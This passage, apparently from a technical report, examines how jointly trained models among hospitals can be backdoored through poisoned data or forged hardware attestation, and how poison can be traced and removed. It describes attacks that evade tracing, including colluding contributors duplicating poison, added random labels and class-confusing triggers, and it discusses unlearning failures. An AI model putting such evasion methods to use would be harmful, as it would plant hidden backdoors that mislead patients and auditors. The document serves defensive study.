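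Excluding physical attacks is reasonable when the machine is in a guarded data centre and the suspect is elsewhere, but much less so in federated learning, where Hospital 7 may train on a server in its own building and can open the case.

Shen and Qin then showed that an attacker may not need physical access. They attacked AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Each chip derives a signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a secret seed. Older versions get a value that has been hashed more times. Nobody can reverse a hash, so flawed old firmware cannot compute the key for a newer version, and a verifier can insist on up-to-date firmware. But anyone who has the seed can compute the keys for all versions.

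Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They could then recover the seed because AMD had blocked reading the fuses that store it, but not writing to them. An attacker needs control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a cloud operator has. Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD on 6 January and 8 April 2026. AMD acknowledged the first, asked for secrecy until 12 May and issued a security brief. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan.

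This attack is a problem even for VerifiableFL, which is designed to tolerate leaks. Its protected environments hold no secrets, and the signing key stays in AMD's security processor, so an attacker who spies on memory finds nothing that helps forge a record. However, Shen and Qin obtained the seed from that security processor, and Guo and colleagues ran their tests on EPYC 7763v chips, which belong to the Milan generation. The prototype also did not fully implement the design, because AMD does not let outsiders modify the security processor's firmware. A program in a more privileged part of the virtual machine signed the records instead.

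### What a forger can do with a stolen key

Suppose the operator of the hospitals' shared machine uses a stolen key to forge the attestation that the hospitals check before they release their decryption keys. The hospitals then send their keys to an ordinary program that the operator controls, so the operator can read every patient's record. The operator skips the duplicate test, adds 250 poisoned records and trains a backdoored model. Finally, it signs a report containing the measurement of the agreed program, the hashes of the ten hospitals' real datasets and the hash of the backdoored model.

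Every link in the chain matches because the operator chose the hashes to match. If a doctor later discovers the backdoor, investigators who rely on the record will look for the poison in the hospitals' datasets, which never contained it.

In federated learning, Hospital 7 could use a stolen key to sign a record saying that the agreed tests ran on its dataset and found no duplicates, even though it never ran them.

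Older records also become less trustworthy, because Milan chips had the flaw from the start. Even if an append-only log shows when each record arrived, an early date does not guarantee that a Milan signature is genuine. Requiring the newest firmware does not help either, since the attacker can forge reports for any version.

The hospitals could refuse reports from Milan chips. AMD gives every chip its own key, so the hospitals could also accept reports only from chips they know to be in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by an organisation as a defence against physical attacks, and *Proof of Cloud* addresses how to show that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre. The hospitals would then partly depend on the honesty of whoever guards the machines.

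They could also run the data checks on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine and require both signatures. A forger would then need keys for both makers' hardware. This works for checks that give the same answer every time, but two training runs on different hardware would rarely produce identical weights.

### Comparison with zero-knowledge proofs

Someone who steals a hardware key cannot use it to forge a zero-knowledge proof, because the proof does not depend on one, but the proof takes far more computation than hardware attestation. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite proofs that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as training for logistic regression, one of the simplest models. If the lower ratio applied to the GPT-2 run that took 401 minutes, the proof would take 144 days, whereas PAL\*M added 24 minutes.

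A hospital that checks a proof relies on the mathematics and the checking software, while one that checks an attestation relies on the processor's maker, everyone with access to the machine and the software inside the enclave.

In joint training, the hospitals might still need an enclave to read the pooled records and produce the proof. A stolen key could then expose the patients' records, but it could not make a false proof pass.

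Laminator's verifier also allows the hospitals to combine the methods. Each hospital could use a zero-knowledge proof for something small, such as the number of diseased patients among its committed records, and rely on attestation for the training run. Someone with a stolen key could still forge the training record, but could not falsify the patient counts.

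## Tracing a backdoor or defect to its contributor

Suppose a year after the ten hospitals release their joint model, a clinic finds that the model called a scan healthy although the patient had a large tumour. The scan has a small mark in one corner. Investigators can learn from a signed training record that ten datasets went into the model, but not which of them caused this error. Researchers call the search for the responsible data traceback.

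### A searchable record of every training example

CalTrain, the enclave system built by Gu and colleagues, prepares for traceback as soon as training ends. A second enclave loads the finished model, passes every training record through it, and stores four items for each record:

Ω = [F, Y, S, H]

F is the record's fingerprint, Y is its label, S is the contributor that supplied it, and H is a hash of the record. The fingerprint is the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for the record, scaled to a standard length. The last layer turns these numbers into a diagnosis, so the model treats scans with similar fingerprints alike, even if they look different to a doctor.

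Investigators would trace the clinic's scan as follows:

1. The clinic runs the scan through the model, which gives the wrong answer, "healthy", and the scan's fingerprint.
2. It sends both to the database, which considers only the records labelled "healthy" and finds those with the closest fingerprints.
3. The investigators see which hospitals supplied these records and ask them for the originals.
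4. They hash each original and compare the result with H, so Hospital 7 cannot hand over a clean scan in place of a poisoned one.

The search measures closeness by straight-line distance. If the clinic's scan had the fingerprint (0.6, 0.8), a record at (0.8, 0.6) would be 0.28 away and one at (1, 0) would be 0.89 away. The hospitals disclose only the few records that the search returns.

### The search among face photographs

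Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, which made the model identify any face as one particular actor if the picture had a certain stamp in the corner. Gu and colleagues combined the poisoned training images with the actor's ordinary photographs from VGG-Face, computed a fingerprint of 2,622 numbers for each image, and looked up the nine closest images for stamped test pictures.

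For a stamped picture of a film director, all nine were poisoned images. For a stamped picture of the actor himself, all nine were ordinary photographs of him, as expected, since the model had identified him correctly. For a stamped picture of an actress, the nine included poisoned images and three photographs of women mislabeled as the actor in VGG-Face. The mislabeled photographs led Gu and colleagues to the inspection described earlier, which found that only 49.7% of the actor's 1,000 images were correct.

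The search therefore also found a fault that nobody had planted, which would help against careless contributors. But Gu and colleagues discuss only three cases and give no overall success rate. They also did not divide the images among contributors, and the backdoored model came from outside CalTrain. *PIFC-CLD*, by Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, similarly combines feature clusters and distances, but for poisoned images with correct labels.

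The search returns the closest records even when nobody has poisoned anything. If the model makes an ordinary mistake on a difficult scan, the nearest "healthy" records may all come from honest hospitals, and the investigators would discover this only by looking at the originals.

### Reluctant contributors and exposed fingerprints

CalTrain's design assumes that contributors will hand over the records investigators ask for. Hospital 7 could say it had deleted them to comply with privacy law, as an honest hospital might have done. The enclave could keep the encrypted originals instead, but then the hospitals would have to leave their patients' records there for as long as anyone used the model.

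Gu and colleagues also assume that nobody can reconstruct a record from its fingerprint. Known reconstruction methods require the complete model. The server's operator might obtain the fingerprints, but it lacks the model's first layers, which leave the enclave encrypted. The hospitals have the complete model but no fingerprints. The protection would fail if one hospital gave the operator its copy of the model. Gu and colleagues expect hospitals not to do this because it would expose their own data too, but a hospital that invented most of its records would have little real data to expose.

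The search can reveal private information. Someone with a copy of a patient's scan can submit its fingerprint, and a distance of zero means the scan was in the pool. The search would also show which hospital supplied it, which the membership attacks described earlier could not do. Gu and colleagues argue that membership inference does not apply to CalTrain because participants never see one another's records, but two hospitals that treated the same patient may both have the same scan on file. The hospitals would have to limit who can search and how often, and keep the exact distances secret.

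### Removing data to see whether the error disappears

A training record can resemble the clinic's scan without having caused the error. A more direct test is to remove some data, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. If training takes a day, testing ten hospitals one at a time takes about ten days. Researchers therefore use approximate unlearning, a short period of extra training meant to remove the influence of chosen records from the finished model.

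*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that searches for the training records responsible for a model's error by repeated clustering and pruning. The method first treats every record as a suspect and groups the records by their gradients. It then makes the model forget one group at a time, and clears the group if the model still makes the error. It stops when it cannot clear any more records.

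Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across all the attacks they tried. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the method flags. They also report that the method withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

MPC makes this kind of search computationally demanding. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) explain in *UTrace* that the servers would have to process the whole dataset in every round of clustering, because skipping cleared records would reveal which ones had been cleared.

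Camel, a 2022 system, instead tests each contributor's whole dataset under MPC. According to Rose and colleagues, it makes the model forget one contributor's dataset at a time and checks whether the error goes away. The forgetting step trains the model to assign equal probability to every answer for that contributor's records. If the records contain the trigger, the model's predictions on other inputs with the trigger also become uncertain.

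Rose and colleagues work out the effect in an idealised model where the trigger appears in no clean record. Let p be the model's confidence in the planted answer, C the number of possible answers, and r the share of the poison held by the contributor whose data the model forgets. The new confidence is

p′ = p + r(1/C − p)

With two possible diagnoses and p = 1, the confidence drops to 0.5 after forgetting a hospital that holds all the poison but stays at 1 after forgetting an honest one.

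### Two contributors with the same poison

Suppose Hospitals 3 and 7 cooperate and each submit the same 250 poisoned records. If the investigators retrain without one of them, the other's copies remain and can keep the backdoor in place. The error then survives all ten tests, so no hospital appears responsible. Exact removal has the same weakness as the leave-one-out value, which is zero for both owners of identical datasets.

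Rose and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which every dataset is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Let α be the clean share of the data. Training minimises

L = α · L_clean + (1 − α) · L_poison

A model with enough capacity can reach the lowest possible loss on both the clean and the poisoned data, because clean records without the trigger do not conflict with the poisoned ones. Such a model also minimises the total loss for any clean share α between 0 and 1. With eight clean datasets and two poisoned ones, α is 0.8. Removing one poisoned dataset raises α to 0.89, but the best model stays the same unless both are removed.

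The investigators could remove hospitals in groups, but ten hospitals form 45 pairs and 385 groups of one to four, so exact retraining would soon become impractical. To avoid being exposed when one hospital is removed, the attackers must each submit a full copy of the poison instead of dividing it. If the two hospitals submitted 125 records each, and 125 were too few for a backdoor, removing either hospital would end the error and expose both.

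Approximate unlearning handles copies better than exact removal does. In the formula above, two hospitals with equal shares of the poison each have r = 1/2, so forgetting either lowers the confidence from 1 to 0.75, which still differs from the result for an honest hospital. With four guilty hospitals holding equal shares, forgetting one lowers it only to 0.875.

Rose and colleagues then designed two attacks on approximate unlearning. One adds many random labels to the poisoned records, so the model only slightly prefers the planted answer. If its confidence in that answer is 0.6 and two hospitals share the poisoned records, forgetting one hospital's data lowers the confidence only to 0.55. The other attack uses a trigger that makes the model confuse every class with another, for example by reading cats as dogs and dogs as ships. This makes the backdoor depend on the model's general ability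 to tell classes apart. Forgetting an honest contributor's data damages that ability and weakens the backdoor, so the honest contributor appears to be a source of the poison.

### Comparing gradients

UTrace, the method proposed by Rose and colleagues, does not remove any data. It measures whether training on each record pushed the model towards the observed error. The program saves checkpoints of the model during training. For a training record z and the misclassified scan x, it computes

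I(z) = Σ ηₜ · [gₜ(z) · gₜ(x)] / (‖gₜ(z)‖ ‖gₜ(x)‖)

where the sum runs over the checkpoints t, ηₜ is the step size, and gₜ(z) is the gradient for the record. The gradient gₜ(x) treats the model's wrong answer, "healthy", as if it were the scan's correct label. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so a record scores highly if learning it and learning the error would change the weights in the same direction.

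In-Run Data Shapley, described earlier, uses the dot product without dividing by the gradients' lengths. The division matters for backdoors because a record that the model has already learned produces a very short gradient. Suppose gₜ(x) is (2, 1), a poisoned record has the gradient (0.02, 0.01), and an ordinary record has (1, 3). The ordinary record has the higher dot product, 5 compared with 0.05, but the poisoned record has the higher cosine, 1 compared with 0.71.

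At a given checkpoint, a record's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the pool. So Hospital 3's copies of a record don't hide Hospital 7's, whereas under exact removal they would.

To score a hospital, UTrace averages its k highest record scores:

s = (1/k) · (sum of the k largest I(z))

Suppose Hospital 7's 250 poisoned records score 0.9 and its other 99,750 records average 0.1. Its average score over all records is 0.102, almost the same as an honest hospital's, but the average of its 32 highest scores is 0.9.

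Choosing k is difficult because the attack is unknown in advance. On CIFAR-10, 32 worked well for several attacks. With four poisoned contributors and a simple patch trigger, raising k from 32 to 64 lowered recall from nearly 100% to under 40%. Rose and colleagues attribute such losses to clean records outweighing poisoned ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each poisoned contributor held about 625 poisoned images, far more than 64.

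Honest contributors with large datasets could also look more suspicious than those with small ones. The highest 32 scores among 100,000 honest records will probably be higher than the highest 32 among the roughly 5,000 pictures that each contributor held in these tests.

UTrace reveals only the hospitals' scores, or a list of accused hospitals, because scores for individual records could aid a membership attack.

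### Tracing after the data are gone

A hospital may have closed or deleted its records by the time someone finds the backdoor. UTrace therefore computes the records' gradients during training and stores them in compressed form. It uses only the gradients of the last layer or two, which saves most of the computation. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix G, which turns it into a much shorter list of numbers. If the program draws the entries of G from a suitable distribution,

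E[(Gu) · (Gv)] = u · v

so the dot product of two short lists equals, on average, the dot product of the original gradients. The program draws a new matrix for each checkpoint, because a single unlucky matrix would distort every comparison.

On CIFAR-10, UTrace stored 64 numbers per image at each of 50 checkpoints. At the same settings, it would store 3.2 billion numbers for the hospitals' million records, or about 13 gigabytes at four bytes each, plus the 50 saved models. CalTrain's fingerprints would take about 10 gigabytes if each were the size used in the face test.

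The compressed gradients still come from patients' records, so the hospitals would have to ask their lawyers whether keeping the gradients is compatible with a legal duty to delete a patient's data. Under MPC, the model's owners hold the gradients only as secret shares. In an enclave, the program could encrypt them.

### How often UTrace finds the right contributor

Rose and colleagues divided each training set among ten contributors and poisoned the data of one to four of them. They tested ten attacks on four datasets: small photographs, pictures of clothing, film reviews and features of Windows programs that may be malware. They compared UTrace with their own implementation of removal by approximate unlearning. To set the score threshold for an accusation, they trained models on clean data and looked at ordinary mistakes. They chose a threshold at which an honest contributor would be accused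 in 0.1% of cases.

The table gives the share of guilty contributors that each method accused in the tests on CIFAR-10, with one and with four guilty contributors.

| Attack | Removal, 1 guilty | Removal, 4 guilty | UTrace, 1 guilty | UTrace, 4 guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch as trigger | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Patch with random labels added | 22.1% | 0% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| Patch that confuses every class | 78.9% | 18.7% | 100% | 78.3% |
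| Both changes together | 0.6% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| Mislabelled group of similar pictures | 92.1% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew (one target picture, correct labels) | 25.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (trigger, correct labels) | 79.4% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Rose and colleagues say they report precision, but their tables list recall and false-positive rates, from which precision can be estimated. With one guilty contributor and a simple patch, removal wrongly flagged 2.47% of the honest contributors. With nine honest contributors, that is about 0.22 false accusations for every correct one, or a precision of about 82%. UTrace wrongly flagged only 0.02% of them, for a precision of about 99.8%. On other attacks, UTrace's false-positive rate sometimes exceeded the 0.1% target, reaching 0.4% in a test with 20 contributors.

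Removal lost most of its recall as more contributors held poison, except with the simple patch. UTrace did better, but in the last two attacks it also failed when the poison was spread across four contributors. Those attacks make slight changes to correctly labeled pictures, and they poisoned only 1% of the training set, compared with 5% for the patch. It is unclear from these tests whether the smaller amount of poison or the correct labels caused the failure. Both methods would probably have trouble with a backdoor made of 250 carefully disguised scans.

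UTrace's ranking of contributors was more reliable than its threshold for accusing them. When one guilty contributor used the Witches' Brew attack, UTrace always gave that contributor the highest score, but the score exceeded the threshold only half the time. An investigator who already knows that an attack caused the error could therefore start with the highest-scoring contributor, but if the error is an ordinary one, that contributor will be honest.

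Results on the other datasets varied just as much. With four guilty contributors, UTrace flagged between 34% and 85% of them in the four attacks on film reviews, while removal flagged at most 5%. On malware, UTrace flagged 98% with one kind of trigger and under 2% with another. Swapping labels on the clothing pictures is closer to a faulty export script than to a backdoor. In that test, recall was 92% with one faulty contributor and 45% with four.

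The experiments gave every contributor nearly the same mix of classes, and UTrace assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. Either condition might fail among hospitals. If the specialist centre supplies most cases of a rare disease, tracing may attribute the model's ordinary mistakes about that disease to the centre's records, and the threshold set on uniform data would not allow for this.

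Rose and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also evade the method with poison that works indirectly, by changing how the network's earlier layers represent images, so that the poison's gradients do not resemble those of the misclassified picture. They did not build such an attack. Their method could also miss a backdoor that the model learns between checkpoints, because they space the checkpoints evenly without knowing when the backdoor will form.

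### Running time

UTrace does most of its computation under MPC during training. For CIFAR-10, preparing the gradients took 374 hours with a version of MPC that assumes the servers follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours, or about 57 days, with one that detects cheating servers. Camel needed 696 and 2,734 hours. These times are for servers in the same data centre.

Tracing one error afterwards took UTrace 44 to 48 seconds with the simpler protocol and 187 to 217 seconds with the stricter one. Over a simulated long-distance connection, the times rose to about 1.8 and 6.2 hours. Camel traced errors faster because it runs the misclassified input through one model per contributor, while UTrace runs it through 50 checkpoints. Under the stricter protocol, Camel took 27 seconds in one data centre and 73 minutes over the long-distance connection.

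An enclave could do the same calculations at close to normal speed. The main extra work would be running every record through the model once per checkpoint. In the CIFAR-10 tests, that is 50 passes without a full backward calculation, compared with 30 ordinary passes for training. If a backward calculation takes about twice as long as a forward one, this would add roughly half the training time.

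### Linking the error to the original data

UTrace assumes that people who report errors are honest. A malicious clinic could report an error the model never made, perhaps to blame Hospital 3. Rose and colleagues suggest addressing this with Arc, the auditing system by Lycklama, Viand and colleagues.

Arc's training receipt contains a commitment to each dataset and to the model, along with the contributors' signatures. When a clinic submits a scan, it receives the answer and an extended receipt that also covers the scan and the answer. The clinic must present this receipt to request an audit, so it cannot request one for a prediction it never received, although it can still submit a strange scan and claim that the answer was wrong. If the data or model that a party supplies for the audit doesn't match the receipt, the protocol identifies that party.

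Checking a large dataset against an ordinary hash under MPC is slow, so Arc uses a polynomial. The hospital treats its data x₁ to x_d as the coefficients of

g(b) = x₁b + x₂b² + … + x_d b^d

and commits to g. At the audit, the servers choose a random b and compute g(b) from their shares of the data. The hospital then proves that the polynomial it committed to has the same value at that point. Suppose the data are 3, 5 and 2, and the servers choose b = 2. The value is 6 + 20 + 16 = 42. If the hospital had changed the 5 to a 4, the value would be 38. Arc works modulo a very large prime, so two different datasets almost never give the same value at a random point. The hospital also adds a secret random number, so the value does not reveal anything about its patients.

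These checks add little time to training. For a network with 3.9 million weights, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 15 hours under MPC, and Arc added 4.1 minutes. The same checks with a standard hash would have added 9.8 hours. For a language model with 85 million weights, training took 5.4 days and Arc added 11 minutes. The checks take longer than a single prediction, adding a few seconds to a few minutes. A prediction's receipt was 720 bytes in the tests and did not grow with the dataset or the model, though it needs an additional signature for each contributor.

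Lycklama, Viand and colleagues timed four audits: one for robustness, one for fairness, one that explains a prediction by its input features, and one that scores training records with nearest-neighbour Shapley values. To attribute an error to a whole contributor, they propose using Camel's removal method, which they did not time and which would have the weaknesses that Rose and colleagues found.

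Arc also requires the hospitals to keep exactly the data they trained on. If Hospital 3 has since deleted one patient's record at the patient's request, its dataset no longer matches the commitment, and the protocol would identify Hospital 3 as at fault. With UTrace the hospital could delete its data, but the model's owners would have to store and protect the compressed gradients for years.

### Federated learning and language models

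In federated learning, the coordinator has no records to fingerprint. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present FLForensics, which they call the first method for tracing poison in this setting. They argue that it is needed because defences during training often work poorly when participants' data differ greatly or many participants are malicious. Data from different hospitals could well differ that much.

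The gradient comparison is harder to apply here. A hospital's update combines the effects of all its records, so a program cannot pick out the 32 most suspicious ones. Rose and colleagues considered scoring each contributor by the gradient of its whole dataset, but dropped the idea because a small amount of poison has little effect on the total. A dishonest hospital can also send an update that does not come from its data. Secure aggregation would also prevent the coordinator from comparing the ten updates. To allow traceback, the hospitals would have to store their updates encrypted and agree on who could later examine them, for example a program in an enclave.

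Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on text using a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, trained for five passes through the data. Backdoors in generative language models are harder to trace because these models may read most of their training text only once. Computing every document's gradient at 25 checkpoints, as they did for the reviews, would require 25 extra passes over the text and take several times as long as the training itself. The program could instead save each document's gradient when training reaches it, but it would have only one comparison per document, possibly from before the model had learned the backdoor.

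Backdoors that appear late are also hard to trace. The one that Hu and colleagues planted emerged during clean fine-tuning. If a hospital discovers such a backdoor after adapting the joint model, the stored checkpoints predate the misbehavior. A gradient computed for the misbehavior at those checkpoints may not resemble the gradients of the poisoned documents, and the hospital's own clean fine-tuning data might appear responsible.

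## What can be done once a contributor is named

Suppose clinics report 10,000 wrong predictions by the joint model, of which ten come from a backdoor and the rest are ordinary mistakes. If the tracing program wrongly names a hospital in 0.1% of the ordinary cases, it does so about ten times. It can correctly name a hospital at most ten times, so a hospital it names is at least as likely to be innocent as guilty.

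Let π be the share of errors that come from an attack, t the share of attacks that the program traces correctly, and f the rate of false accusations. The chance that an accusation is right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If 0.1% of contributors are attackers and 0.1% of honest contributors are falsely accused, only half of accusations are right even when every attacker is caught. When a lone attacker used Witches' Brew, UTrace identified them only half the time. At that detection rate, only a third of accusations would be right.

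*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the same problem in network security. Ordinary traffic is so plentiful that even a low false-positive rate produces a huge number of false alarms, and an analyst has to examine each one. In joint training, examining a false alarm may mean opening patients' records. Rose and colleagues add that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner.

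Published false-positive rates also differ in what they measure. If the 0.1% applies to each honest hospital separately, the program has ten chances to accuse a hospital wrongly for every ordinary error. False accusations then rise to about 100, and only one accusation in eleven is right. Rose and colleagues set their threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate on ordinary errors and report detection rates per contributor, so their false-positive rate is probably per contributor too.

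Error rates for detectors of poisoned samples are usually measured per record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest hospital with 100,000 records would have about 100 flagged, so a rule that blamed any hospital with a flagged record would blame all ten hospitals. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a poison filter that looks for examples ranking high on several signals. On clean collections of captioned images, the filter did not reliably leave the data intact.

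Specialist hospitals may face a higher rate than the others. Jia and colleagues found that Poison Forensics and GAS, the gradient comparison that UTrace builds on, worked less well when the training data were unbalanced.

Investigators can improve these odds by looking for signs of an attack before they trace anything. For the clinic's scan with a mark in one corner, they could erase the mark and run the model again, then add the mark to other patients' scans. If the diagnosis changes each time, the error is probably not an ordinary one. Suppose this screening keeps all ten attack cases and only 100 of the ordinary errors. Even at a false accusation rate of 0.1% per hospital, the program would then make about one false accusation and up to ten correct ones. But if a trigger is too faint for anyone to notice, the investigators would drop a real attack.

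### A procedure for the inquiry

The hospitals could agree on the following steps before training:

1. The clinic presents its receipt for the prediction, and a doctor from outside the group confirms that the answer was wrong.
2. Investigators test for a trigger.
3. A program in the enclave computes the scores and shows people only the ranking of hospitals.
4. The named hospital opens its highest-scoring records to the enclave, which checks them against the hospital's dataset commitment.
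5. A doctor bound by confidentiality examines those records, mixed with random ones from all ten hospitals, without knowing which are which.
6. The hospital answers the findings before anyone decides on a penalty.

The mixing in step 5 matters because a doctor who expects to find poison may see it in any unusual scan. But it exposes some uninvolved patients' records to one more person, so the sample should be small.

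A trusted auditor could not replace the commitments. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues point out that a party may change its data before the audit, deliberately or by accident, and that the auditor would have to watch all of training and prediction to notice.

A guilty party might also try to stop the audit. Many MPC protocols let any participant halt the computation without being identified. For audits, Arc requires a protocol that identifies whoever halts. Only the parties running the audit learn who it was, because a protocol that proved it to everyone would be too slow. The hospitals would therefore have to agree on what counts as evidence in a later dispute. With an enclave, the problem is simpler, since everyone can see which hospital has not released its key.

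Even with Arc's receipts, a clinic that wanted to harm Hospital 3 could submit odd scans until one of the errors implicated it. If each error has a 0.1% chance of implicating Hospital 3, the clinic has a 63% chance of at least one such result after 1,000 errors. The service should therefore count each clinic's predictions and reports, and the inquiry should consider both counts.

### Malice, intrusion and carelessness

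The opened records may show what happened but not who intended it. A faulty export script usually leaves a simple pattern, such as the wrong label on every early case after a software update. A mark that appears only on mislabelled scans points to an attack, but the attacker could be the hospital's management or an intruder in its database.

Timing can help distinguish an unusual contributor from a compromised one. Besides comparing federated participants with one another, *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares each participant's updates with its earlier ones, using a Kalman filter, a standard technique for predicting the next value in a noisy series. A specialist hospital's updates would look unusual in every round, whereas those of a hospital that an intruder broke into would change at a particular date. Investigators could compare that date with the hospital's access logs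 and the signing times of its diagnoses. A hospital that poisoned its data from the start would show no such change.

The accused hospital also holds the logs and signing keys, so its management could fake an intrusion. The contract can reduce this difficulty by making each hospital responsible for the security of its own systems. The hospital would then owe the cost of repair whether or not it acted in bad faith, and the group would need to prove intent only for harsher penalties.

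### Deleted records and refusals

If a hospital has deleted a record at the patient's request but kept its hash, it can still open every other record in its Merkle tree, and the missing record leaves a visible gap.

The number of missing records is evidence. Suppose 1% of Hospital 7's patients have asked for deletion, and the enclave requests its 32 highest-scoring records. There is only about a 0.4% chance that three or more would be missing by chance, so if 20 are missing, Hospital 7 should explain why. This calculation assumes that deletion requests are unrelated to the scores, which may be wrong if many patients with the same rare disease asked for deletion together. The hospitals should log each deletion when it happens, so that nobody can delete records after an accusation and claim that a patient had asked earlier.

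If a contributor refuses to open records that still exist, the contract can treat the refusal as a breach with its own penalty, such as exclusion, without treating it as proof of poisoning. An honest hospital may refuse because its lawyers object, and the inquiry in an enclave is meant partly to address that objection.

### Retraining without the poisoned data

If the inquiry confirms that Hospital 7's data caused the error, the surest repair is to retrain the model without any of it. This is practical for a model that takes a day to train, but it discards 99,750 good records along with the 250 poisoned ones. If Hospital 7 is the specialist centre, the new model may no longer recognise the rare disease treated there.

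Removing only the flagged records preserves more data but relies on finding nearly all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that any poison left in the data puts the trigger back into the retrained model. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the harm even when the researchers deleted 80% of the manipulated records.

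For the hospitals, the result would probably depend on how many poisoned records remain. If Hospital 7 supplied 250 poisoned records and the investigators found 80% of them, 50 would be left, fewer than the 100 documents that did not reliably plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If it had poisoned 1% of the pool, or 10,000 records, the same 80% detection rate would leave 2,000.

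In a voting scheme like SafeNet, the servers can drop Hospital 7's model, because no other model has learned from its data. Any hospital that has adapted a jointly trained model to its own patients needs a new copy and has to adapt it again.

### Whether unlearning removes poison

Unlearning, which some tracing methods use to test suspects, is also a tempting repair when retraining takes weeks.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge film reviews. None matched retraining against all the attacks.

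In one attack, 750 poisoned images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on the clean images alone raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. Gradient ascent, which reverses training by raising the model's loss on the poisoned samples, reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. Further clean training was much less effective against attacks aimed at particular inputs, but ordinary accuracy stayed high, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

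Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a test for leftover influence. Before training, they added a random noise pattern ξ to some of the samples. Afterwards they computed g, which shows how the model's loss on the original sample changes with each input value, and then

I = (g · ξ) / (s‖g‖)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has forgotten the pattern, I averages zero over many samples. The test found traces in models that had passed a standard membership inference test. The ten hospitals could use it to check an unlearning method, by adding such noise to a few harmless records in advance.

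The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures and checked both on simple models. Poison moves the weights further than the same number of random clean samples would, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in a direction that the clean data hardly affect, so further training on clean data does not push them back. Unlearning therefore needs the poisoned records, which Hospital 7 may have deleted or refused to open.

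*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", argues that poisoning tests are useful because they examine a model's behaviour. A model can stop reproducing a text while its behaviour still reflects what it learned from that text.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the unwanted records, removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's version of the method reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), gradient ascent on about 1,000 detected samples hardly affected a text summariser's quality. The program took small steps and went back to an earlier copy of the model if quality fell below 95% of the original score. The repair took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics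 processor.

Another weakness of gradient ascent is that lowering the model's confidence in the planted answer raises its confidence in the other answers. With only two diagnoses, a mark that used to make the model label every scan "healthy" could end up making it label every scan "diseased", and a test that counted only the original error would still show success.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, try to make the trigger irrelevant instead. Their program estimates the trigger from suspicious samples and inserts it into clean texts. If p is the model's list of probabilities for a clean text and q the list for the same text with the trigger, training reduces

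KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where KL measures how much one list differs from the other. The sum is zero when the trigger makes no difference. Further terms keep the model accurate on clean texts and close to its old weights.

Chapagain and colleagues tested the method on five language models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger, and compared the repaired models with models retrained on clean data. In 30 of the 45 combinations, the repaired model's accuracy on texts with the trigger was closer to the retrained model's than the best competing method's was. In one case the gap was 0.36 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the best competing method. In the worst case, where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the repaired model classified only 46.8% of the triggered texts correctly, while the retrained model classified 78.5% correctly. All the tasks involved sorting texts into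 two or four classes. The method depends on a good estimate of the trigger, and the researchers state that it does not guarantee deletion.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which contributors supply data chosen to make certain unlearning methods run slowly, then later ask for its deletion. Hospitals that offer deletion by unlearning should limit its running time and retrain when a request exceeds the limit.

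The ten hospitals' model is small enough that retraining it without Hospital 7 is the better choice. Unlearning could serve as a stopgap while the new model trains, or as an alternative when a model is too large to retrain.

### Deposits, exclusion and contract terms

A contract can require each hospital to pay a deposit that it loses if an inquiry finds deliberate poisoning. Let G be the attacker's gain, d the chance that the group catches it, and P the deposit. The deposit deters an attacker who cares only about money if

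dP > G

If a contributor stands to gain one million euros from poisoning and the chance of detection is 50%, the deposit has to exceed two million to deter it. When three contributors shared the Witches' Brew poison, UTrace identified only 1.39% of the guilty contributors, and at that rate the deposit would have to exceed 72 million. Few hospitals could pay that, and a saboteur or an outside intruder may not care about the money.

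A large deposit also makes false accusations more expensive. If the tracing program alone decided who forfeits a deposit, each honest hospital would lose its deposit about ten times through the 100 false accusations in the earlier example. Forfeiture should therefore depend on the result of the inquiry.

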